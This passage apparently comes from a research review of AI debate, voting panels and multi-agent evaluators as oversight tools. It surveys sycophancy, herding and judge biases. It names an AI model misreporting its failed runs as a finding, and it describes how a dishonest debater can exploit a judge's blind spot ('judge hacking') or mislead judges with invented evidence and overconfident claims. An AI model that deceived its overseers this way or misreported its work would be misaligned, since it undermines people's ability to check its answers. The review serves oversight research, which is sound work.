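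Carro and colleagues did not test voting in mixed panels, although they had the separate verdicts needed to do so, so their results don't show whether discussion improved accuracy more than a vote would have. After the debate but before discussion, individual judges in the mixed panels of seven were right 58.3% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 68% of the time, compared with the 64.3% that individual judges averaged after discussion. Correlated errors would lower the vote's accuracy, perhaps by a lot.

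### AI judges without implanted beliefs

Carro and colleagues also ran single judges with no implanted belief. These runs are better evidence about ordinary AI judges. The following counts are calculated from the reported percentages.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 13 of 30 | 2 of 168 |
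| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 6 of 14 | 0 of 184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 10 of 16 | 11 of 180 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 8 of 27 | 11 of 171 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 5 of 28 | 17 of 162 |

Only GPT-5.2's change was statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected the largest share of its mistakes but still ended slightly below where it started, because it had many more right answers to lose.

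Three small open models, with four to eight billion parameters, became less accurate after debates. Gemma-3-4B fell the most, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Much of the loss came from a bias toward whichever argument appeared first. Llama-3.1-8B was right 83.3% of the time when the correct side came first and 42.4% when it came second.

The runs with implanted beliefs did not predict these results well. Without an implanted belief, GPT-5.2 gained 5.6 points from debate, but with a false one it fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro barely changed without one, but rose from 3.5% to 20.2% with a false one. How readily a model abandons an instructed belief seems to be different from how well it judges a debate on its own.

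One reason is that the judges' instructions conflicted. The prompt told them to answer from the assigned perspective and set aside their general knowledge, but also to change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. A judge that stuck to a false belief may have given more weight to the first instruction. AI judges also followed their implanted beliefs more closely than people followed their own. Their first answers matched the implanted belief 87% of the time, while people's first answers matched their general belief 67% of the time.

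Implanting beliefs is still useful for some questions. An operator's instructions may contain a false premise, and the experiment shows that a debate often fails to change a judge's mind about it. The method also makes it easier to observe how a minority behaves, because it produces evenly split panels of otherwise identical judges, which would be rare in normal use. But whether a vote helps depends on how often ordinary judges are wrong and how much their errors overlap, and the method can't measure either. Carro and colleagues ran no panels without implanted beliefs, so their study leaves open whether ordinary AI judges would benefit from voting after a debate.

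### Juries as a guard against judge error

A jury might help when a dishonest debater can exploit a judge's mistake, a problem that the theory of debate usually excludes by assumption. In the prime-counting debate described earlier, the judge only has to test one number at the end. Suppose the judge is reliable except for a mistaken belief that 91 (7 × 13) is prime. A dishonest debater claims that there are 173 primes up to 1,024 instead of 172, and at every split puts the extra prime in the half that contains 91. The honest debater correctly challenges that half each time, until only 91 is left. The judge declares it prime, so the dishonest debater wins, and can win this way every time even though the judge is right about the other 1,023 numbers.

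Researchers call this *judge hacking*. Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026), as summarised by Carro and colleagues, show that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and propose diverse juries as a possible defence. If three judges have different blind spots, two of them will recognise that 91 is not prime and outvote the third, but voting won't correct a mistake that all three make.

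Geoffrey Irving's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) likewise distinguishes random variation in human judgements, which more sampling can overcome, from systematic error. Prior beliefs are one likely source of systematic error. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn that evaluators' biases can undermine oversight of more capable models.

Carro and colleagues' results fit the warning about shared errors. Among human groups in which most members started with a false general belief, the share voting for the right statement rose from 19.4% before the debate to 41.7% after it, so most groups still reached the wrong verdict. Among panels of three Claude copies with a misled majority, the share was 12.1% both before and after the debate.

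More elaborate ways of combining answers have limits too. *RoPoLL* (2026), a theoretical study of AI juries that score answers, proves that a single corrupted judge can distort an ordinary average by any amount, while a more robust average tolerates corruption in up to half of the jury. One bad judge can do less damage in a majority vote because it has only one vote. But in many of Carro and colleagues' panels, more than half of the judges were misled, which is more than even the robust average is designed to handle.

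A panel of people may judge better than a panel of AI models if people's errors are more varied. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that shared weights, data and training may make AI outputs more correlated than human ones. The human votes in Carro and colleagues' data came close to the accuracy expected from independent voters. This is encouraging, but the data covered only 72 groups, and many of the participants knew little about the topics. People with the same professional training could share more misconceptions.

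*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists several ways to reduce systematic human error that still need testing. These include weighting ratings by confidence, pooling ratings from several people, and letting raters talk before they rate. Carro and colleagues' experiments with human judges modestly support pooling and weakly support weighting, but give no support to having judges talk after a debate.

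None of these experiments tests a jury against a debater that looks for its blind spots. Carro and colleagues' debaters had to defend assigned statements and did not know what the judges believed. To test whether juries protect against judge hacking, researchers would have to let a dishonest debater choose which point the judges must finally decide, then compare a mixed jury with a single judge on the points the debater chose.

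## Studies of sycophancy and herding among evaluators

When AI judges discussed a debate, those in the minority often switched to the majority's verdict, even when their own was correct. Experiments that track individual answers also show that language models readily abandon correct answers when other agents disagree.

### Three routes to false agreement

Suppose five evaluators of the drug claim from the first section all end up answering "supported", although the abstract has no data on deaths.

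Evaluators may come to agree through *sycophancy*, which means deferring to another's stated view without a reason that bears on the truth. For example, one evaluator writes, "The abstract doesn't mention deaths." A colleague replies that lower blood pressure saves lives, and the evaluator answers, "That's a thoughtful point, and I now agree that the claim is supported." The colleague has quoted no evidence about deaths, and the evaluator hasn't asked for any.

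In herding, the same evaluator changes its verdict because it is outnumbered. It might write, "Since the other four all find the claim supported, I'll revise my verdict."

When all five agents share a mistake, such as equating lower blood pressure with fewer deaths, they answer "supported" in the first round and none changes its verdict.

Independent voting prevents sycophancy and herding, because both require communication, but it does not prevent shared mistakes. Sakai and colleagues tested 16 voters drawn from one small model. On 3,933 questions, at least 12 of them agreed on an answer, but based on the reported accuracy figures, that answer was right only about 67% of the time.

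Real transcripts are harder to interpret than these invented ones. In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, Weng, Chen and Wang (2025) asked two models to explain answers that other agents had apparently influenced. Llama3-70B's explanations mentioned the influence in 160 of 254 cases, but Qwen2-72B's did so in only 7 of 260.

In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) forced agents to answer right after reading their peers' messages, before writing any reasoning. Among agents that changed their answer during a discussion, 49% to 65% already gave the new answer when forced to answer early, compared with 13% to 35% of agents that changed their answer while reconsidering alone. Much of the reasoning in a discussion may therefore justify a decision the agent has already made, so a plausible reason in the transcript doesn't rule out sycophancy.

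### Right answers lost during discussion

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, formed ten different groups of three agents from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The agents answered separately, then read one another's answers and revised their own twice. The researchers compared the majority vote before and after discussion on three benchmarks, using 100 questions from each.

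Discussion lowered the vote's accuracy in 21 of the 30 comparisons. Averaged over the ten groups, accuracy fell by 3.4 percentage points on both common-sense questions and MMLU exam questions, and rose by 0.3 on school maths. Many of the individual differences are within the margin of error, but the group with two Llama agents and one weaker Mistral agent lost 6.8 to 8.2 points on every benchmark, even though the stronger agents were in the majority. Accuracy changed by less than one point in the group of three GPT-4o-mini agents.

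Agents switched from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right, and they were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it. This fits herding, but when only one agent is right, the question is probably hard, and that agent may have been unsure from the start. It might have changed its answer even without reading the other agents' answers.

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) added controls for this. Ten copies of a model each answered a question, then revised their answers twice after reading the other nine answers. In one control, called self-correction, each agent revised its answer without seeing anyone else's. In the other, agents read reasoning about unrelated problems, to test whether a longer prompt is enough to change their answers. GSM-Hard contains school maths problems with unusually large numbers, and MMLU-Hard contains exam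 questions in subjects such as physics and formal logic. The last two columns describe what happened during discussion.

| Benchmark and model | Accuracy after discussion | After unrelated reasoning | After self-correction | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% | 6.9% | 18.8% |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% | 10.9% | 8.0% |
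| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% | 70.0% | 10.7% |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% | 12.9% | 18.9% |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% | 21.4% | 15.8% |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% | 14.8% | 17.7% |

Discussion scored below self-correction in all six cases and used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens, although the differences in score for Llama were not statistically significant. Qwen's discussions on GSM-Hard corrected far more answers than they spoiled, but self-correction still helped more.

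On MMLU-Hard, agents adopted the previous round's most common answer 70% to 86% of the time. This is consistent with herding, but the figure includes cases where the majority was right. Showing each agent fewer answers made little difference. On GSM-Hard, Qwen adopted the most common answer 69% of the time when it read two peers' answers and 73% when it read nine.

Ministral's 70% on GSM-Hard probably isn't a sign of extreme sycophancy, although it looks like one. Its agents agreed with one another less after discussion than after self-correction, and they also scored 17 points lower after reading unrelated reasoning than after self-correction. The model seems to have handled the long prompt poorly. The 350-token limit may also have cut off some answers, because the reported token counts imply that Ministral's last-round answers averaged about 338 tokens.

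### Peers that are wrong on purpose

For their benchmark BenchForm, Weng and colleagues had six scripted agents answer each of 3,299 reasoning questions before the tested model did. They then counted the questions that the model had answered correctly alone but got wrong when it answered after the scripted agents.

The largest models from five families lost an average of 23.5% of their right answers when the peers simply gave a wrong answer. They lost 31.3% when the peers had been right in earlier rounds and then gave a wrong answer, and 47.2% when the peers had been wrong earlier and then gave the right answer. In that last setup, the models abandoned their own right answer when peers they had reason to distrust agreed with it, so reducing deference could cause a different kind of error. Results varied widely between the models, which date from 2024 or earlier. In the last setup, Llama3-70B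 lost 69.9% of its right answers and GPT-4o lost 26.6%.

In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) tested which features of a message make a model change its answer. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 400 humanities questions that it could answer confidently, along with other models' arguments for a wrong answer.

| What the model read | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| A user insisting on the wrong answer | 44% |
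| Three unnamed arguments for the wrong answer | 36% |
| The same arguments, plus a line stating that all three agree | 81% |
| Three arguments with model names, plus that line | 76% |
| Two arguments for the wrong answer and one for the right answer | 5% |

Adding one sentence that stated the agreement more than doubled the rate, although the model's input already included all three arguments for the same answer. Adding names did not increase it further. One correct dissenter almost eliminated the effect, and stating the right answer without an argument worked 80% to 90% as well as giving a full argument. This small model therefore seems to have responded more to which answers had support than to the reasons for them.

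Batra and colleagues split peer messages into an answer and the reasoning behind it, and found that the reasoning shifted Qwen3.5-9B's preference about twice as much as the answer did.

Agents also drift towards the majority when no agent has been scripted to give a wrong answer. In *An Empirical Study of Group Conformity in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), initially neutral agents took part in more than 2,500 simulated debates on contentious topics and tended to move towards the larger or more capable side.

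### What unanimity is worth after a discussion

Batra and colleagues also measured how discussion affects the whole group. Three copies of a model answered a question separately, then discussed it for three rounds. In the control, the copies reconsidered alone for the same number of rounds. Compared with the initial vote, discussion raised accuracy by 1.2 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-E4B, and by a statistically insignificant 0.5 points for Llama-3.1-8B.

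Yet all three agents agreed on a wrong answer more often after discussion than after reconsidering alone, by 3.1 points for Qwen, 3.6 for Gemma and 7.4 for Llama. When a two-to-one split ended in unanimity, the group settled on the initial majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time. Such discussions would slightly help a researcher who uses only the majority verdict, but a researcher who relies on unanimity to decide which answers are safe to accept would accept more errors.

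To express this loss of independence, Batra and colleagues calculate how many independent voters the three agents are worth,

*n* = 3 / (1 + 2*ρ*),

where *ρ* is the error correlation. Three agents with unrelated errors are worth three voters, and three that are always right or wrong together are worth one. After twelve rounds of discussion, the agents were worth 1.02 to 1.07 voters, which means an error correlation of at least 0.90. After twelve rounds of reconsidering alone, they were worth 1.70 to 2.10. These figures cover only questions on which the agents initially disagreed, so they leave out mistakes that all three copies shared from the start.

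Sycophancy may not explain all of this convergence. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), researchers weakened a pattern of internal activity linked to sycophancy, but the agents' outputs still became more alike as they interacted.

### When a debater concedes too much

Sycophancy can also lead the judge of a debate to the wrong verdict. Suppose the skeptic in the drug debate writes, "I accept that blood pressure is a fair stand-in for mortality." The judge then lacks the argument that should have decided the case, and may take the concession as evidence that the point is sound. Now suppose the claim is only that the drug lowers blood pressure, which the abstract does support. If the supporter abandons this claim because the skeptic objects that 60 patients are too few, the judge may wrongly reject it. In theory, a judge can learn from what an able opponent leaves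 unchallenged, but not if the opponent stays silent to be agreeable.

In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) define a sycophantic debater as one that puts harmony before its assigned job, and a sycophantic judge as one that repeats a confident or polished answer without assessing it. They tested groups of Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3-70B agents, with and without a judge that had to choose one of the agents' answers. They looked at questions on which the agents had initially disagreed and at least one had been right.

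On common-sense questions, pairs without a judge failed to reach the right consensus in 80% to 86% of these cases. With a judge, the final answer was wrong in 36% to 41% of them. The comparison is skewed in the judge's favour, because a pair without one also counts as failing if the two agents keep disagreeing. With three agents, adding a judge raised this failure rate in five of eight settings.

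Yao and colleagues then used prompts to make agents more or less agreeable. Two Qwen agents scored 82.0% to 83.9% on the common-sense questions and did worst when both were as agreeable as possible. A Qwen agent paired with a Llama agent scored 79.0% to 82.1% and did best when both were inclined to disagree. These are small differences among dozens of combinations. Making the judge more or less agreeable had little effect.

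None of these agents had to defend an assigned side, so the results don't show how often a committed skeptic would concede. A designer could reduce the risk by letting debaters concede only facts they can point to in the evidence. The skeptic could also end every turn by naming what the claim still lacks, so that admitting a real fall in blood pressure would not mean dropping the objection about deaths.

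### Leaving the checks to others

Agents can also fail together without any of them changing an answer, because each does its own part and none checks the whole. Psychologists call this *diffusion of responsibility*. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied it in *Aligning AI Teams* by asking Claude models to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. Either one agent did all the work, or a project manager divided it among eight coding agents.

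The teams' programs caught fewer cases. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about five for Opus 4.1 and one for Sonnet 4.6. But more capable models did not always have larger gaps. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap.

Missing cases also saved money, so a lower score partly reflects a different trade-off between safety and cost. But in the transcripts, teams less often ran the finished program on real data, noticed missed cases or tried to fix them. In a statistical model, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the sepsis gap. That estimate shows an association, and the AI model that labelled the transcripts could see how each run had turned out, which may have influenced its labels. On the news task, the behaviours consistently accounted for part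 of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable fix was to make one agent responsible for the whole system's safety and give every agent a written safety specification. On the sepsis task, this brought the teams back to the level of a single agent.

Evaluators on a panel might likewise check less carefully if they know that others are checking too. Srinivasan and colleagues did not test claim verification, but a cautious designer could avoid telling evaluators about the rest of the panel. In a group discussion, the designer could make one agent responsible for rereading the abstract before the group accepts a claim.

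### Remedies against false agreement

The table gives the routes that each remedy can block, judging from the experiments and from how the remedy works.

| Remedy | Sycophancy | Herding | Shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on separate first verdicts | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hide identities | Partly | No | No |
| Hide vote counts | No | Partly | No |
| Require a reason for every change | Partly | Partly | No |
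| Use different models | No | No | Partly |
| Appoint a dissenter | No | Partly | Only if the dissenter notices the mistake |

In the studies by Wynn and colleagues, Bertalanič and Fortuna, and Batra and colleagues, all agents answered separately before any discussion, but many later gave up right answers. Collecting separate verdicts first therefore protects a panel from this only if the final vote uses them.

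**Hidden identities and vote counts.** In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2026) removed the labels that tell agents which answers are their own and which come from peers. With labels, agents deferred to peers far more often than they favoured their own earlier answers. Kumarappan and Mujoo's results suggest that hiding the vote count matters more than hiding names, since removing the line about agreement reduced the share of answers that agents abandoned from 81% to 36%. Even with the count hidden, an evaluator can count the arguments it reads, so a stricter design would show one argument for each verdict, however many evaluators chose it.

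Descriptions of a peer's reliability also influence agents. All three models in Batra and colleagues' study responded more to a peer's track record than to whether it was a professor. Hiding an accurate record could remove useful information, but a designer shouldn't include a record without measuring it.

Changing the instructions does not reliably stop agents from abandoning right answers. Wynn and colleagues told agents that they would earn a reward for each right answer and should maximise it. The agents did not switch from right to wrong answers significantly less often, and in many cases they switched more often. Weng and colleagues asked models to double-check their answers. When previously reliable peers gave a wrong answer, this cut the share of right answers that Llama3-70B lost from 44.4% to 22.8%, but raised Qwen2-72B's share from 30.5% to 45.0%. Kumarappan and Mujoo's best defensive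 prompt lowered the rate of abandoned answers by 65 points in the situation they wrote it for, but by only 14 to 28 points in others. *CONSENSAGENT* (Pitre, Ramakrishnan and Wang, 2025) proposes optimising prompts systematically, which may help if the tests cover enough situations.

None of these instructions required a reason taken from the evidence. Parmar and colleagues' work on data tables suggests that such a rule could help if agents can check the reasons. No quotation can show that data are missing, so a rule that requires quotations for scientific claims would also have to allow a change to "not enough evidence" whenever no evaluator can find a sentence covering the disputed part of the claim.

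Mixing models can make shared mistakes less common, but it doesn't stop agents from giving in to one another during discussion. In Wynn and colleagues' study, a group of one GPT-4o-mini agent and two Mistral agents scored 65.8% on MMLU when it voted before discussion and 58.8% after discussion. In the experiments with implanted beliefs, mixed panels improved when they talked, so the effect of discussion depends on which models take part. A designer without labelled claims to test this on would do better to have the models vote separately.

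**An appointed dissenter.** Kumarappan and Mujoo's dissenter worked well, but it always argued for the right answer, and a real panel doesn't know which answer is right. Since the dissenter needed hardly any argument to be effective, a mistaken one might weaken a correct majority just as easily. Dissent also doesn't help every model. In Weng and colleagues' study, Qwen2-72B lost about 30% of its right answers when six previously reliable peers all agreed, and about 40% when one of them dissented. An appointed dissenter should therefore look for gaps in the evidence and be free to report that it found none.

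## Studies of bias in the judge

In a judged debate, one agent alone decides the verdict, so any *judge bias*, a systematic tilt caused by something other than the evidence, affects every verdict. Voting reduces the effect of a bias only if the voters don't share it.

Some biases differ from model to model. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026), 20 AI judges read arguments from two opposing advocates. Three judges leaned significantly towards the party that spoke first and five towards the party that spoke second, so a mixed panel could cancel much of the bias. By contrast, in *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), four models compared pairs of chatbot replies and picked the reply shown first 78% of the time on average, so a vote among those four would keep most of that bias.

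### Speaking order

Suttle and Lillis used 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the real judges had disagreed. Each AI judge read the facts and one argument for each party, then named a winner. The researchers later reversed the order of the parties and asked again. They also measured how often each judge gave its most common verdict when it read only the facts.

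| Judge | Winner changed when the order was reversed | Chose the party presented first | Gave its most common verdict without arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11% | 51% | 92% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 17% | 51% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, longer thinking | 18% | 44% | 97% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, reasoning | 24% | 57% | 88% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 35% | 35% | 88% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 58% | 51% | 72% |

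Some of these changes are random. A judge that gives its usual verdict 92% of the time may give different verdicts on up to 15% of repeats (2 × 0.92 × 0.08), so chance alone may explain Gemini's 11%. For Claude, the same calculation gives at most 6%, well below the observed 18%. But reading two good arguments may also make a verdict less stable, and only a repeat with the same arguments in the same order could separate that effect from the effect of order.

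Most of GPT-5-nano's verdicts changed when the order of the parties changed. It favoured the first party in some cases and the second in others. Overall it chose the first about half the time, so counting how often each position wins would miss this bias.

In Awuni and colleagues' study, the judges reversed 55.4% of their verdicts when the two replies swapped places. Random variation alone can't explain a rate above 50%, because if a judge picks reply A with probability *q* regardless of the order, two separate verdicts differ with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*), which is at most one half. The judges were older open models, and the worst, Gemma 2, reversed 78.8%.

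A more capable judge can be more sensitive to speaking order. In the debates on COVID-19 and climate claims in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, whether the correct debater spoke first affected GPT-4o's judgments more than those of the much smaller Qwen-2.5-7B. Order also affected human judges in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), who were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second.

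Speaking order can't affect an evaluator that reads one claim and one abstract, because there are no debaters. If an evaluator reads several abstracts, their order might matter. A designer can give each evaluator a different order, so that the vote averages out some of the effect.

### Length and tone

Researchers have measured the effect of length less precisely. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) compared models' rankings of arguments in online debates with those from a formal scoring method. With a plain prompt, the models did best on short arguments and struggled with long ones. Worked examples and step-by-step reasoning reduced the difference.

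This shows that length affects a judge's accuracy, but not that judges prefer longer arguments. The clearest sign of such a preference comes from Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, whose critic won almost every debate by writing at length until they gave it a word limit. Equal word limits are an easy precaution.

The effect of a confident tone is also hard to isolate. In Suttle and Lillis's experiment, each advocate argued for either side at random, so they would have won equally often if only the merits of the case had mattered. Instead, the strongest advocate beat the weakest in 63% to 91% of trials, depending on the judge. GPT-5.1 with medium reasoning sided with the stronger advocate about 70% of the time.

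Some of this advantage may come from better legal points. When two copies of the same advocate argued against each other and only one had read a summary of the real arguments, the better-informed copy won more often in all eight pairings, but usually by a small margin. Neither test compared a modest and a confident version of the same argument, so the size of the effect of tone alone is unknown. Evaluators who vote independently don't read debaters' rhetoric, but an abstract that overstates its results could still mislead them.

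### Preference for familiar text

A judge that rates its own model's text highly may be biased, or the text may be good. To separate these explanations, Awuni and colleagues had judges from four model families compare replies from all four. The Yi judge gave Yi's replies 49.7% of the available support, while the other three judges gave them 42.1%, so the Yi judge favoured its own family by 7.6 percentage points. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's replies 62.0% and the others gave them 54.4%, so its bias was also 7.6 points. Without the other judges' ratings for comparison, the Yi judge would have looked neutral and the Qwen judge much more biased.

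The average bias was 6.7 points. Each judge also assigned tokens in its own family's text about twice the probability it assigned to tokens in other families' text. Allowing for this difference reduced the estimated bias by 61%, which suggests that judges favour wording that resembles their own.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested another explanation, that judges can't tell which answer is better. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was worse and replaced it with a similarly bad answer from another model. Judges chose the replacement nearly as often as their own, so uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. On reading comprehension, for example, Llama 4 Scout preferred its own worse answer 35.3% of the time, only 6.5 percentage points more often than it preferred another model's.

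More recent models showed no general preference for their own work when they couldn't recognise the wording. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) asked ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, to choose 20 story elements from a shared list and then rate their own and one another's choices. Kimi K2.6 rated its own choices 1.09 points higher than the others' on a seven-point scale, but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's choices among the best. The general preference disappeared after Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the choices and how strict each judge was.

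Labelling a choice "your own selection" raised its rating by about 0.4 points compared with labelling it as another model's, whether or not the label was true. Judging story outlines is very different from judging medical claims, so the effect may not carry over, but hiding authorship has no drawback.

Current models can still miss serious flaws in their own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was testing. A judge that misses such a flaw in its own work might also miss it in another model's work. That would be poor judgement rather than self-preference, and Roytburg and colleagues' test can tell the two apart.

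In a debate, a designer can avoid most of this bias by using the same model for both debaters, since the judge then has no reason to find one side's wording more familiar. Independent evaluators are exposed to the bias when a related model wrote the claim or summarised the evidence. Using evaluators from several model families would help, but changing the mix of a balanced panel changed 18.5% of outcomes in Awuni and colleagues' data.

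### Prior views and neutral verdicts

A judge's view of the topic before it hears any arguments also influences its verdict. Suttle and Lillis asked each judge to decide a case from the facts alone, then to decide it afresh from the same facts and an argument for the other side. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its verdict in 7% to 11% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 11% to 18% and GPT-5.1 in 17% to 19%, depending on how much reasoning the model was allowed. DeepSeek changed its verdict in about three quarters of cases, and Qwen3-32B in more than 80%.

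Keeping the first verdict isn't necessarily a mistake, because experts disagreed about all of these cases. For a scientific claim with clear evidence, however, a judge that rarely changes its verdict would also keep its wrong ones, and one that usually does would be unsafe to use with a single adviser. Independent evaluators have prior views too, and copies of one model are likely to share them.

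Showing a judge its first verdict had opposite effects on different models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with longer thinking changed its verdict in 55% of cases when the first one was in the conversation, up from 11% when it wasn't. For GPT-5.1 with low reasoning, the share fell from 19% to 6%. Claude's result looks like sycophancy, since the new argument appeared to come from a user who disagreed with its answer.

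Judges can also avoid choosing a side. Awuni and colleagues dropped a fifth model, Falcon 40B, partly because it declared a tie in 88.5% of its judgements, compared with an average of 3.4% for the other four. DebateCV's untrained moderator had a milder form of this bias. Separate evaluators can be just as biased towards neutral verdicts, and if most of them return one, the majority verdict is neutral too.

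A common remedy for order bias is to score a pair as a tie when the judge's verdict reverses with the order. When Awuni and colleagues did this, more than half of all results were ties. In claim verification, a system should record an unstable verdict as an abstention, not as "not enough evidence".

### Debaters who mislead the judge

Debaters can exploit a judge's weaknesses. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* by having models look for errors in GPT-4's answers. Debaters on opposing sides often invented evidence, for example by misstating what the task required, and used overconfident phrases such as "fundamentally flawed". Agents seeking consensus tended to repeat each other almost word for word.

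Chen and colleagues explain this with game theory. Debaters who care only about winning can send messages that are equally likely whether their side is right or wrong. A sensible judge then learns nothing from the debate. Agents seeking consensus may provide some information but drop disagreements that could have changed the verdict. Agents who aim to inform the judge keep those disagreements. In theory, therefore, collaborative debate does at least as well as consensus-seeking discussion, which does at least as well as competitive debate.

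This ranking is less informative than it looks because the definition assumes the worst outcome that the debaters' incentives allow for competitive debate, and the best outcome for the other two. Collaborative agents also have the goal of informing the judge by definition, whereas a real model is only prompted to do so. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that competitive debate can be informative, as it was in the experiments by Khan and colleagues and by Kenton and colleagues.

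Their own procedure, ColMAD, still has two debaters with opposing answers and a judge, but it tells each debater to supply what the other has missed and accept the other's valid points. Each debater must quote the task, and a program checks that the quotations are exact. Each also names a possible weakness in its own argument and states its confidence. The debate takes place only if the two models initially disagree.

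The main measure was the F2 score, 5*PR* / (4*P* + *R*), where *P* is the share of flagged answers that contain an error and *R* is the share of wrong answers that the procedure flags. It gives more weight to *R* than to *P*. With GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B as debaters and GPT-4o-mini as judge, ColMAD averaged 83.5 over ten repeats, compared with 82.1 for consensus-seeking discussion and 62.1 for competitive debate. The better of the two models scored 81.0 on its own. In a single run of each procedure, ColMAD also beat voting for all six pairs of models, by 2.9 to 13.1 points.

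But about 63% of GPT-4's answers contained an error, so a judge that flagged every answer would score about 89, higher than the average of any model or debate in the study. The number of answers each procedure flagged can be calculated from the reported F1 and F2 scores. The table gives this number for the same two models as above, on the task closest to claim verification, in which GPT-4 had checked claims against supplied evidence.

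| Procedure | F2 score | Wrong answers caught | Answers flagged | Share of flagged answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive debate | 63.7 | 53 of 85 | 76 | 70% |
| Vote | 83.3 | 76 of 85 | 116 | 66% |
| Consensus-seeking discussion | 85.5 | 79 of 85 | 122 | 65% |
| ColMAD | 85.5 | 80 of 85 | 128 | 63% |

ColMAD flagged 128 of at most 140 answers, and the flagged answers were no more likely to contain errors than the full set, so the judge barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Competitive debate missed many errors, but its flags were the most informative. On this task, the large difference in F2 mainly reflects how readily each judge reported an error.

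The transcripts provide better support for collaboration. On answers where the models initially disagreed, an independent rater found the largest share of supported statements in ColMAD's debates and the largest share of contradicted ones in competitive debates. Removing the quotation check only lowered ColMAD's average F2 with Llama as judge from 86.20 to 86.15. A debater can quote a passage exactly and still misinterpret it. The choice of models mattered more, since every form of debate between two copies of GPT-4o-mini did worse than one copy alone.

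### Why a debater's confidence is poor evidence

ColMAD gives the judge each debater's stated confidence to help it weigh the arguments. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) suggests that this information is unreliable. Ten models took part in 60 debates on policy questions and privately estimated their chance of winning after each of three speeches. Only one side can win, so the average should be 50%. It was 72.9% after the opening speeches and 83.3% after the closing ones. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides ended with an estimate of at least 75%.

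Differences in ability don't explain this, because models debating copies of themselves raised their estimates of their chance of winning from 64.1% to 75.2%. Even when the instructions stated that the chance was exactly 50%, the average estimate rose from 50.0% to 57.1%. The models date from early 2025, and they estimated their chance of winning rather than of being right, so the figures may not apply exactly to debates about scientific claims.

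A judge should count confidence as evidence only if debaters on the right side express it more often than debaters on the wrong side. Suppose, with invented figures, that 70% of right debaters and 65% of wrong ones say they are very confident. A judge that starts at even odds should raise its probability that a very confident debater is right from 50% to just 52% (0.70 / (0.70 + 0.65)). If both debaters say they are very confident, the probability stays at 50%. The simplest safeguard is to remove confidence statements from the transcript, unless tests on claims with known answers have shown that they predict which debater is right.

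### Three checks on a judge

All figures in these checks are invented.

A user gives the judge 100 debates twice, once with the supporter speaking first and once with the supporter speaking last. "Rejected" covers both "refuted" and "not enough evidence".

| | Accepted with supporter last | Rejected with supporter last |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted with supporter first | 44 | 4 |
| Rejected with supporter first | 18 | 34 |

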